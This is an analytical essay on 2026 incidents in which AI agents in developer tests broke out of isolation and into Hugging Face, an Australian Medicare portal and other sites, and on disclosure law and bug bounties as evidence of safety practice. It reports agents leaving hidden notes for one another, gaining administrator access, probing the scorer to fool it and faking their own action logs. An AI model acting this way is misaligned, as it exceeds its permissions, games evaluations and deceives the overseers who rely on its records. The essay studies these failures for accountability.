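The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", excluding the most capable state attackers. When Anthropic applied this standard to Claude Opus 4, it described some of its controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its network. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with commitments to third-party audits but criticises version 3.0 for retreating from Anthropic's promise to pause development. When Cathedral's researchers got into Anthropic's business systems, the public had to rely on the company's statement that the weights were safe.

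Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. These levels are more precise than a phrase like "most attackers", because RAND has published what each one requires. But outsiders can't see which level Google has reached, and the AI Safety Index recommends that the company set up an independent audit. The Index also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

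### Who disclosed first

In 2026, incidents tested developers' claims about isolation and monitoring more rigorously than any questionnaire had. The table gives the main dates, with a dash where a date is still unclear.

| Incident | Event | Developer's detection | Notice to those affected | First publication | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI: 21 July) | Hugging Face |
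| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before publication | — | By 7 September | Reuters |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | — | — | By September | — |
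| Meta | — | — | — | Months after the event | Meta |

In all three OpenAI cases, someone else made the incident public first, although in the Australian case OpenAI had told the affected agency two weeks earlier. The wiki case reflects worst on OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, the company confirmed that its agents had taken over the site only after Reuters reported the takeover, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

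Anthropic announced its own incidents, which Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces to badly configured tests going back to April. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records.

The Gemini case is poorly documented. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, describes it as the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems. That claim is doubtful if Anthropic's incidents began in April. Even less is documented about Meta. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports only that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI each disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

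A company may also report more incidents because it has looked harder. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records. At the same inquiry, Anthropic said it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

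### How OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

During OpenAI tests in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well the models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The tests ran with some safeguards switched off and were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got online anyway.

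Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company said it did not yet know whose model was responsible or whether the attacker had reached customers' data. It still gave users enough information to protect themselves: an AI system had carried out the attack, the attacker had taken some internal data and credentials, and users should replace their access tokens.

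OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems. Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

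OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, one day after making the connection. That was very fast, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, since Hugging Face's notice was already public and law enforcement had been informed. OpenAI said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and called the test environment "highly isolated".

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a less favourable picture:

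- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a service meant only for downloading software. By 26 May some had also reached the internet through it, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.
- On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service in the same way. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
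- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access, took the service offline and made repairs. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents found a new way to leave notes and got onto the internet again.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's first disclosure, the July post, mentioned none of them, though they are the best public evidence of how its monitoring worked in practice. OpenAI labeled that post preliminary and may not have connected the signs by then.

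### Two reports on one attack

On the same day as OpenAI's report, two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. The lengths of the two documents come from Fortune (2026), and the other details come from the reports.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July | Mainly 7–13 July |
| Evidence | Its own systems, logs and staff | About 1,300 records of agents' work, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
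| Main subjects | How the agents got out, what they reached, how staff responded, planned fixes | What the agents did and why, how they worked together, whether they hid it |
| Outside the scope | | Safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's response and planned fixes |

The OpenAI and METR reports cover different material, so one can't be used to verify much of the other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was out of scope. Both reports agree that the research prototype did most of the damage, and METR says it accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

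OpenAI and METR differ in emphasis on how unusual the attack was. OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including tasks that turned out to be impossible. But METR cites ExploitGym's estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task demands. The combination of events may have been rare, but impossible tasks were common in this test, and several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

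METR also corrected OpenAI's account of the models' likely motive, which OpenAI's first post had described as stealing test solutions from Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some had experimented with faking the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small-scale fakes. The faked records matter more than the stolen data for judging OpenAI's monitoring, because monitoring relies on such records.

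METR took no payment for the investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100. METR says on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a footnote, METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by the findings. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission also shows the weakness of an arrangement in which the company under investigation can decline the next one.

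The investigators' access improved a lot over time. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

METR then tested whether this set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. If OpenAI had withheld many records, many messages on the board would have had no identifiable author. The test is limited because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, but few outside reviews of an AI developer have included any check of this kind.

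Three people couldn't read all the material in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. METR saw no instance of the model lying but could not rule it out.

The Decoder reports that, in METR's view, a full investigation would also cover which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. That might take weeks or months, whereas a narrower investigation can establish basic facts sooner. The August report is of the narrower kind and does not explain why OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, which is probably the most revealing question about the company's safety practice.

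### A break-in reported as a vulnerability

The Medicare incident was much less harmful, but OpenAI handled it worse. An internal agent was researching public spending on medicine. When a government statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and retrieved non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

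Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of past test and training runs, had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident.

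OpenAI said it spent the second gap "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Hugging Face had published within three days while acknowledging that it still lacked some of the most important facts. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told the Australian inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, and that it had learned to do so "even with partial information".

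The way OpenAI gave notice caused further delay. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address that the public uses to report flaws. Services Australia's staff saw the email about 36 hours later and triaged it like any other tip. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident low impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

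People who report vulnerabilities ordinarily stop once they have confirmed that a fault exists. Here OpenAI's own agent had already exploited the fault and taken files, so the agency needed to investigate an intrusion as well as repair a flaw. OpenAI's email described what the agent had read and offered supporting evidence, but it came through a channel meant for ordinary vulnerability reports. OpenAI's rules for flaws in other people's products allow it to publish when there is credible evidence that somebody is exploiting one. Those rules were evidently not written for cases where OpenAI is the one exploiting the flaw.

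The government shares responsibility for the remaining two weeks. The documents show that a security official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, and that staff worried the company might go public first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he said the agent might also have interacted with three other government sites, and that his deputy called those contacts "entirely normal". By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state sites.

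Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it. But when only the developer can detect an incident, the public record depends on the developer's willingness to report, and delays are easy to hide.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting on itself

On 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki case became public, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets rules for disclosing model behaviour that the developers did not intend. Reports on six earlier cases came with it. In one, from October 2025, a model had uploaded a file to the public internet so that it could cite the file as a source, and the public learned of this 11 months later.

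OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to a system card. Now any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it. Published reports describe what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the problem.

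The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes a limit of six business days for cases that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a closer look. The six-day limit doesn't cover the time OpenAI takes to decide that a case is ready. Complicated cases, particularly ones that involve other organisations, get a slower review. OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice in the meantime, and may delay details for legal or security reasons.

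If the 12-day limit had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, about two weeks before OpenAI told the agency. In practice, the case would have qualified for the slower review because it involved another organisation. It was not among the six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September, when Services Australia was still investigating. Incidents that harm outsiders therefore have the loosest deadline for publication. This is reasonable because the victim may need time to repair its systems, but it makes a firm deadline for privately telling the victim even more important.

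The rules are also voluntary, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. It warned that the six cases do not show how often its models misbehave. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes reports in the promised form, but not how many cases it chose not to publish.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law that turns some of these promises into legal duties. It requires large frontier developers, broadly those with over $500 million in annual revenue and very large training runs, to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights against theft or tampering. A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. A company's commitments can still be weak, but the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, with penalties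 of up to $1 million per violation.

Companies may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The only other incidents that count are those that cause catastrophic harm and those in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in almost certainly doesn't qualify. The Hugging Face attack might, because some agents tried to fake their records, but a lawyer could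 argue that small experiments did not make a catastrophe much more likely. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so even if a company complies fully, outsiders may see only an anonymised annual summary.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers more kinds of incident. Developers sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Signatories promise to send the authorities a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the five-day category fairly well, at least for the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less clear how the Code treats a prototype that the company never meant to release.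 The German wiki incident fits no category cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

These reports also go to officials rather than the public. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand further documents, and it issued requests for information in August 2026. Regulators may therefore know much more about a developer's security than the developer has published.

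New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires an independent auditor to check developers' claims, and the lack of such checks is the most persistent gap in the published material. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, would address that gap. How much outsiders learn will depend on whether the auditors examine research systems as well as products, and on how much of their findings the public can read.

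Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule. A duty to notify the victim promptly would have helped in the Medicare case even if the public had heard nothing for another month.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Companies can reasonably object that detailed publication helps attackers. A full description of how a developer guards its model weights would show a thief which defences to expect. An account of how agents broke into a company could help others repeat the break-in, and OpenAI expects criminals to copy and refine the methods its agents used.

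The objection to publishing a flaw is strongest before the flaw is fixed. If OpenAI had announced the Medicare flaw on 12 August, anyone could have looked for it in the portal, which stayed online until 15 September. But the objection doesn't justify withholding the details from Services Australia, whose staff needed them to fix the flaw and could be told privately. Most of the avoidable delay in that case came before the private notice.

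The objection that disclosure is dangerous is much weaker after a repair, judging by what companies have chosen to publish. Once Hugging Face had closed the route the attacker used, it outlined how the attacker got in. OpenAI's August report, published about six weeks after the attack became public, contains far more technical detail than anyone would need to judge the company's safety practice. After publishing that much, a company can hardly claim that the date of an ignored alert is too dangerous to reveal.

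METR attributes several of OpenAI's redactions to intellectual property rather than security, including the limit on quoting the agents' reasoning and the removal of some context on how the prototype was trained. These details may be legitimate business secrets, but withholding them protects OpenAI from competitors rather than Hugging Face from attackers.

For the defences around model weights, the objection remains serious even in normal times, because the company can't resolve it with a simple repair. An auditor could inspect the controls in confidence and publish an opinion on whether they meet a named standard, such as one of RAND's levels, along with the date and the systems examined. A thief would learn very little from that. If the auditor also stated, as METR did, whether the company had withheld anything important, readers could tell whether a report omitted details out of caution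 or lacked substance.

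## Whether a bounty or a published policy indicates stronger safety practice

People often treat a bounty or a published policy as a sign that an AI developer is careful. The reasoning has four premises:

1. A careless company would find it harder to run a bounty than a careful one would.
2. Companies that pay for reports fix the flaws described in them.
3. The bounty covers the risks that matter most.
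4. Companies follow their published rules.

If all four premises were always true, a bounty would come close to proving good practice. Even if a premise is quite often false, a bounty is still some evidence of good practice, as long as careful companies are more likely than careless ones to offer bounties.

### What a bounty costs a careless company

A careless company's products contain more flaws, so its bounty should bring in more valid reports and cost more. But the extra cost is too small to deter a large AI developer. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI's security rewards averaged $590.95 over three months in early 2026. At that average, a careful developer that receives 50 valid reports a year would pay about $30,000, and a careless one that receives 300 would pay about $177,000. The difference is a little more than the cost of two engineers by Walshe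 and Simpson's estimate. A company that decides severity and payment at its own discretion can also pay less by rating reports as less severe.

Supporters could reply that the payments are a smaller burden on the company than the scrutiny. A bounty invites strangers to look for faults and creates a written record of what the company knew. If the company then ignores serious reports, the researchers may complain in public. This risk deters careless companies from offering bounties, but only where researchers are free to speak. According to the Future of Life Institute, people who report flaws in Google's AI products control when they publish, though Google expects advance notice. A careless company would take a bigger risk under those terms than under a bounty with a strict confidentiality agreement, so Google's terms are better evidence of care.

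### From payment to repair

Paying for a report makes a fix more likely, because the company has accepted that the flaw is real and could hardly claim not to have known about it if somebody later exploited it. In its earlier bounty rules, OpenAI promised to fix confirmed vulnerabilities "in a timely manner" but set no deadline. It also promised to credit the first person to report a unique vulnerability if the report led to a change in code or configuration, so a public credit is some evidence of a fix.

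Repairs can still stall after a company has paid a bounty. During its security sprint in 2026, OpenAI found a gap between the patches its engineers had merged into the code and the fixes running on its machines. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, which was fast, but at least that many had been open at a company with a long-running bounty. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how long they had been open or whether outsiders had reported any of them.

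In OpenAI's defence, it found the gap because it checked, and a company that never checks may have a wider one. But the evidence in OpenAI's favour is the check, and a company can run a bounty without ever checking. Outsiders usually can't check repairs on OpenAI's own servers.

### Risks beyond an outsider's reach

Bounty researchers can test only what a company lets them reach, which is mostly its released products. They can't try to steal model weights from a research network or watch how staff use an unreleased model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad use inside the company; Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished before that stage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which no public bounty covered.

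Even a bounty aimed at a serious risk may leave much of that risk unmeasured. Biological jailbreak programmes test whether someone can get certain answers from a model. A company could learn how much those answers help by running a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. The institute's reviewers noted that no company had run one on the flagship models they examined.

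A bounty may also be evidence about risks it doesn't cover, because a company that handles outside reports well probably has competent security staff, who may also guard its model weights. This inference is plausible for closely related work but less so for model safety. xAI, which makes the Grok models, pays for reports of conventional security flaws and explicitly excludes model behaviour. According to the institute's grading sheet, xAI usually sorts reports within about a day and resolves them within about three weeks. Yet the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. One company can't settle the question, but this case shows that a company can be good at handling ordinary bug reports without being good at safety research.

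### Published rules and actual conduct

Companies have some reason to follow their published rules, since false statements can damage their reputation and in some cases break the law. But companies' records often differed from their policies where the institute's reviewers could compare them. The reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had whistleblowing records that did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company, though some of the other cases are only allegations.

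Companies can also change their commitments. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at certain danger levels. The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing the gap between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said publicly and what their companies did.

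The rules of a bounty are probably more reliable than a pledge to pause. Each time researchers send a report, they test the company's promise to answer within three days, and they know at once if the company breaks it. A pledge to pause may go untested for years, and the company could then lose its lead over competitors by keeping it. Published rules are therefore most trustworthy on matters that researchers can see, such as response times and rewards, and are weaker evidence about what happens inside the company afterwards.

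### How much a bounty changes the odds

None of the four premises is simply false, so a bounty should count as some evidence of strong safety practice. To illustrate how much with invented numbers, suppose 100 developers have strong safety practice and 100 have weak. If 90 of the strong developers and 50 of the weak ones run bounties, someone who knows only that a developer has a bounty should put the chance that it is strong at 64% (90 of 140). For a developer without a bounty, the chance is 17% (10 of 60).

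Before we know whether a company has a bounty, the chance that its safety practice is strong is 50%. Finding a bounty raises that chance by 14 percentage points, while finding none lowers it by 33. The absence of a bounty is stronger evidence because weak companies are five times as likely as strong ones to lack a bounty, while strong companies are only 1.8 times as likely as weak ones to have one.

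The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of all companies that are strong, s the share of strong companies with a bounty and w the share of weak companies with one, then:

chance that a company with a bounty is strong = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × w)

The result depends heavily on the share of companies with strong safety practice to begin with. If only one in five is strong, a company with the same bounty has a 31% chance of being strong, up from 20%, so it is still probably weak.

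The shares of companies with bounties can also change, as the table shows. It assumes 100 strong and 100 weak companies throughout.

| Situation | Strong companies with a bounty | Weak companies with a bounty | Chance of being strong with a bounty | Chance of being strong without one | Companies without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 50 | 64% | 17% | 60 |
| Nearly everyone has a bounty | 98 | 90 | 52% | 17% | 12 |
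| Some strong companies close theirs | 70 | 50 | 58% | 38% | 80 |

Once nearly every company has a bounty, we learn almost nothing from finding one. Lacking one is as bad a sign as before, but only 12 of the 200 companies lack one. Large developers seem to be close to this point. All five US-owned developers that the institute graded have some kind of bounty, so having one can't help anyone choose among them, though the terms might, because they still vary.

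If strong companies close their bounties because of invalid reports written by AI, as curl's developers did, a missing bounty would be a much weaker sign of carelessness. The last row describes this possibility.

Several signs together may be little better evidence than one, because one security team often writes all the documents. Suppose that a company is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a bounty, a disclosure policy and a safe harbour are each 1.8 times as common among strong companies as among weak ones. A company with one of them would have a 64% chance of being strong. A company with all three would have an 85% chance if the three were independent, but still only 64% if companies always adopted them together. Piao and colleagues found that policies mentioning AI are more complete in almost every respect, which suggests that such documents do tend to come together.

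### The AI Safety Index

The probability example would be more useful with real measurements of how good each company's safety practice is. The nearest public substitute is the AI Safety Index that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. Its reviewers graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators. One of the six indicators for risk assessment is "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities", which mainly concerns flaws in how models behave.

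The table shows the grades beside the bounties listed on the institute's grading sheet. Scores use the US scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Developer | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Bounty on the grading sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | Biological jailbreaks, up to $35,000; security flaws |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, $25,000 |
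| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Flaws in Google's AI products, up to $20,000 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | Privacy and security flaws in Meta AI, $500 to $30,000 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | None found |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | Conventional security flaws, up to $20,000 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | None found |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | None found |

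The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C overall, but the text of its results gives a C+. The C fits the other grades better, since a C+ is worth 2.3.

The grades in the table can't show that bounties predict good practice, because bounties count towards the risk assessment grade, which counts towards the overall grade. The five developers with a bounty average 1.78 overall, and the four without average 0.64. In risk assessment, every developer without a bounty received an F and every developer with one did better. A company with a bounty may score higher partly because it has a bounty.

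A bounty probably has little direct effect on a company's overall grade. If reviewers had weighted every indicator within an area equally, bounties would have made up a sixth of the risk assessment grade and a thirty-sixth of the overall grade. Raising a company's bounty mark from F to A would then add 0.11 points to its overall grade. But the reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so the true effect is unknown.

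The larger problem is that on many of the other indicators, companies also get credit for publishing things, such as a safety framework, test results and the instructions they give their models. A company that publishes readily will probably have a bounty and score well on these indicators, even if its unpublished work is no better than anyone else's.

The grades for current harms offer a slightly better test, because they don't count bounties and depend more on how models and companies have behaved. The gap is much smaller there, with an average of 1.48 for developers with a bounty and 1.03 for those without. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the first average to 1.18. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no public bounty, scored higher than Meta and xAI, which have one. Nine companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and these grades have their own distortions. For example, a company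 with more users is likely to face more lawsuits over harm.

Changes over time don't favour bounties either. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C, although the company had opened a public safety bounty and a new biological contest in the meantime. A company can therefore add bounties while a group of experts is losing confidence in it. The reviewers were judging many other things, so the lower grade doesn't show that the new bounties were worthless.

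### Meta's praised bounty

A short description of a bounty can easily mislead. In its list of companies' progress, the Future of Life Institute praises Meta because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors". But in its grading sheet, the institute describes Meta's bounty as restricted to privacy or security issues, such as extracting a model's training data, and it described the restriction in almost the same words in 2025. The praise may rest on other information, such as Meta's answers to the institute's survey, but someone who read only the list would probably expect Meta to pay for dangerous jailbreaks.

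The praise may be right, but Meta still received a D+ both for risk assessment and overall. The reviewers wanted measurable danger thresholds and a way to audit Meta's safety framework, and a bounty provides neither.

The sheet also omits some bounties, including the public safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March, before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The only OpenAI bounty it lists is the GPT-5.5 contest. A customer comparing suppliers could easily miss a public bounty too, since a professional team collecting evidence on nine companies did.

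### What the index could not grade

The institute acknowledges that it can't assess "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", because companies rarely publish that information. It also can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are true. A company may therefore get a low grade because it does little or only because it publishes little. The theft of a powerful model's weights would be among the worst security failures for a developer, and the index contains almost no evidence about which company is best protected against it.

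The institute is also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about jailbreak bounties, which would achieve less for these models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its refusals. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no public bounty for flaws in the services it runs itself.

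Publishing grades may also change what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". The index has done some good if companies respond by improving their security. But opening a narrow bounty is much cheaper than accepting an independent audit, and companies that want a better grade may start with the cheapest improvements. Bounties would then become more common without any change in safety practice, as in the second row of the probability table.

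### OpenAI's payout figures

Payout totals may be better evidence than the existence of a bounty, because they show that the company has accepted real reports. OpenAI's totals come from the counts that Bugcrowd displays. Fortune (2023) reported the first total, and two months later The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported another. Later totals appeared in eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine.

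| Date | Security flaws rewarded so far | Rewards per month since the previous count | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2023 | 14 | — | $1,287.50 |
| Mid-June 2023 | 50 | About 17 | About $786 |
| March 2025 | 209 | About 7 | — |
| March 2026 | 409 | About 17 | $590.95 |

The 409 rewards show that OpenAI's security bounty is active and that people keep finding valid flaws, but not whether its products are becoming safer. The monthly rate of rewards more than doubled in the last of these periods. OpenAI had raised its top reward in March 2025 and was releasing new products, and AI tools were making flaws easier to find. Any of these could explain the increase, but so could worse code.

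The average reward fell even though the maximum rose fivefold. Researchers may have been reporting less serious flaws, either because serious ones had become rare, which would be good news, or because people who found them were taking them elsewhere, which would be bad. OpenAI may also have been rating reports more harshly, which would be bad news too. Outsiders can't distinguish these possibilities without the number of rewards at each level of severity.

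The 200 rewards of the last year would have cost about $118,000 at the average of $590.95 each. This is a rough estimate because the average covers only three months. It is not far above the $84,000 a year that Walshe and Simpson found for an average programme. OpenAI's higher rewards of November 2026 will probably raise the average, so an increase next year may reflect only those higher rewards.

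### Six safety rewards

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had produced only six rewards by early June 2026. The average over the previous three months was $250, which is also the minimum reward. The security bounty had produced 409 rewards, but it had been open for almost three years, while the public safety bounty had been open for about ten weeks. A fairer comparison is with the security bounty's first nine weeks, when it paid 50 rewards, still far more than six.

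The figures are also hard to reconcile. Quinn counted two safety rewards, averaging $500, within days of the public launch. With a minimum of $250 each for the other four, all six should average at least $333. OpenAI may have paid one or both of the first two during a private phase before the public launch, too early to count towards the lower three-month average. Or Bugcrowd may calculate its averages differently. With so few rewards, one payment can change the average a lot, so the average is weak evidence of how generous OpenAI is.

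The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests three explanations for the low total. OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be limiting what counts to save money. The post describes the first as the most likely. Two other explanations are possible. OpenAI can move a report from the safety bounty to the security bounty, so some findings about AI may appear in that bounty's larger total. OpenAI may also have been slow to decide on reports it had received.

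OpenAI could settle much of this with figures that it presumably has:

| Explanation | What OpenAI's records would show |
|---|---|
| The products are robust | Many skilled people tested for many hours, but few attacks worked |
| Few people are looking | Few reports of any kind, from few active testers |
| The rules are too narrow | Many harmful attacks rejected as out of scope or too unreliable |
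| OpenAI undervalues reports | Many downgraded reports that independent judges rate as more serious |
| Reports move to the other bounty | Agent hijacks among the security rewards |
| Decisions are slow | A long queue of reports without a decision |

More than one explanation may be true. Some evidence suggests that the rules are narrow, since they exclude jailbreaks entirely and require an agent hijack to work at least half the time. Robust products seem less likely to be the whole explanation, because nobody yet knows how to train a model that never follows planted instructions. But this judgement rests on general evidence about AI models, and OpenAI's own records could overturn it.

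A company could also estimate how many flaws its bounty researchers miss by hiring a team to search separately and comparing the results. Suppose the researchers have found six ways to hijack an agent, and the hired team finds twelve, including two of those six. The team has found a third of the flaws that the researchers found. If it has also found a third of all the flaws that exist, there are about 36, and the two groups together have found only 16. This calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but both groups will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than 36. If the hired team worked hard and found nothing new, that would be much better evidence of robust products than a low number of rewards.

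### Published details that would be stronger evidence

A published detail is strong evidence if weak companies could rarely produce it. Suppose there are equal numbers of strong and weak companies, and 60% of the strong ones but only 5% of the weak ones could publish an auditor-confirmed record of quick repairs. A company that published such a record would have a 92% chance of being strong, and one that didn't would still have a 30% chance. Unlike with a bounty, publishing this kind of evidence changes the estimate more than not publishing it.

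The most useful single figure would be the time from receiving a report to deploying a fix in the product, broken down by severity. xAI's bounty is the only one on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet that comes with typical times for sorting and resolving reports, and those date from 2025. Such figures can make a company look faster than it is if they leave out unfinished work. If a company fixes six flaws in ten days each and leaves four open for 200 days, the median for the fixed flaws is ten days. Companies should therefore also publish the number and age of the reports still open.

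Companies should also publish how many reports they rejected and why. A high rejection rate means little by itself now that people submit so many invalid reports written by language models. Having an outsider read a random sample of the rejected reports would be a better check. If none of 50 were valid, the 3/n rule for an upper bound would give 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of all the rejected reports were valid. The outsider could do this under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the result.

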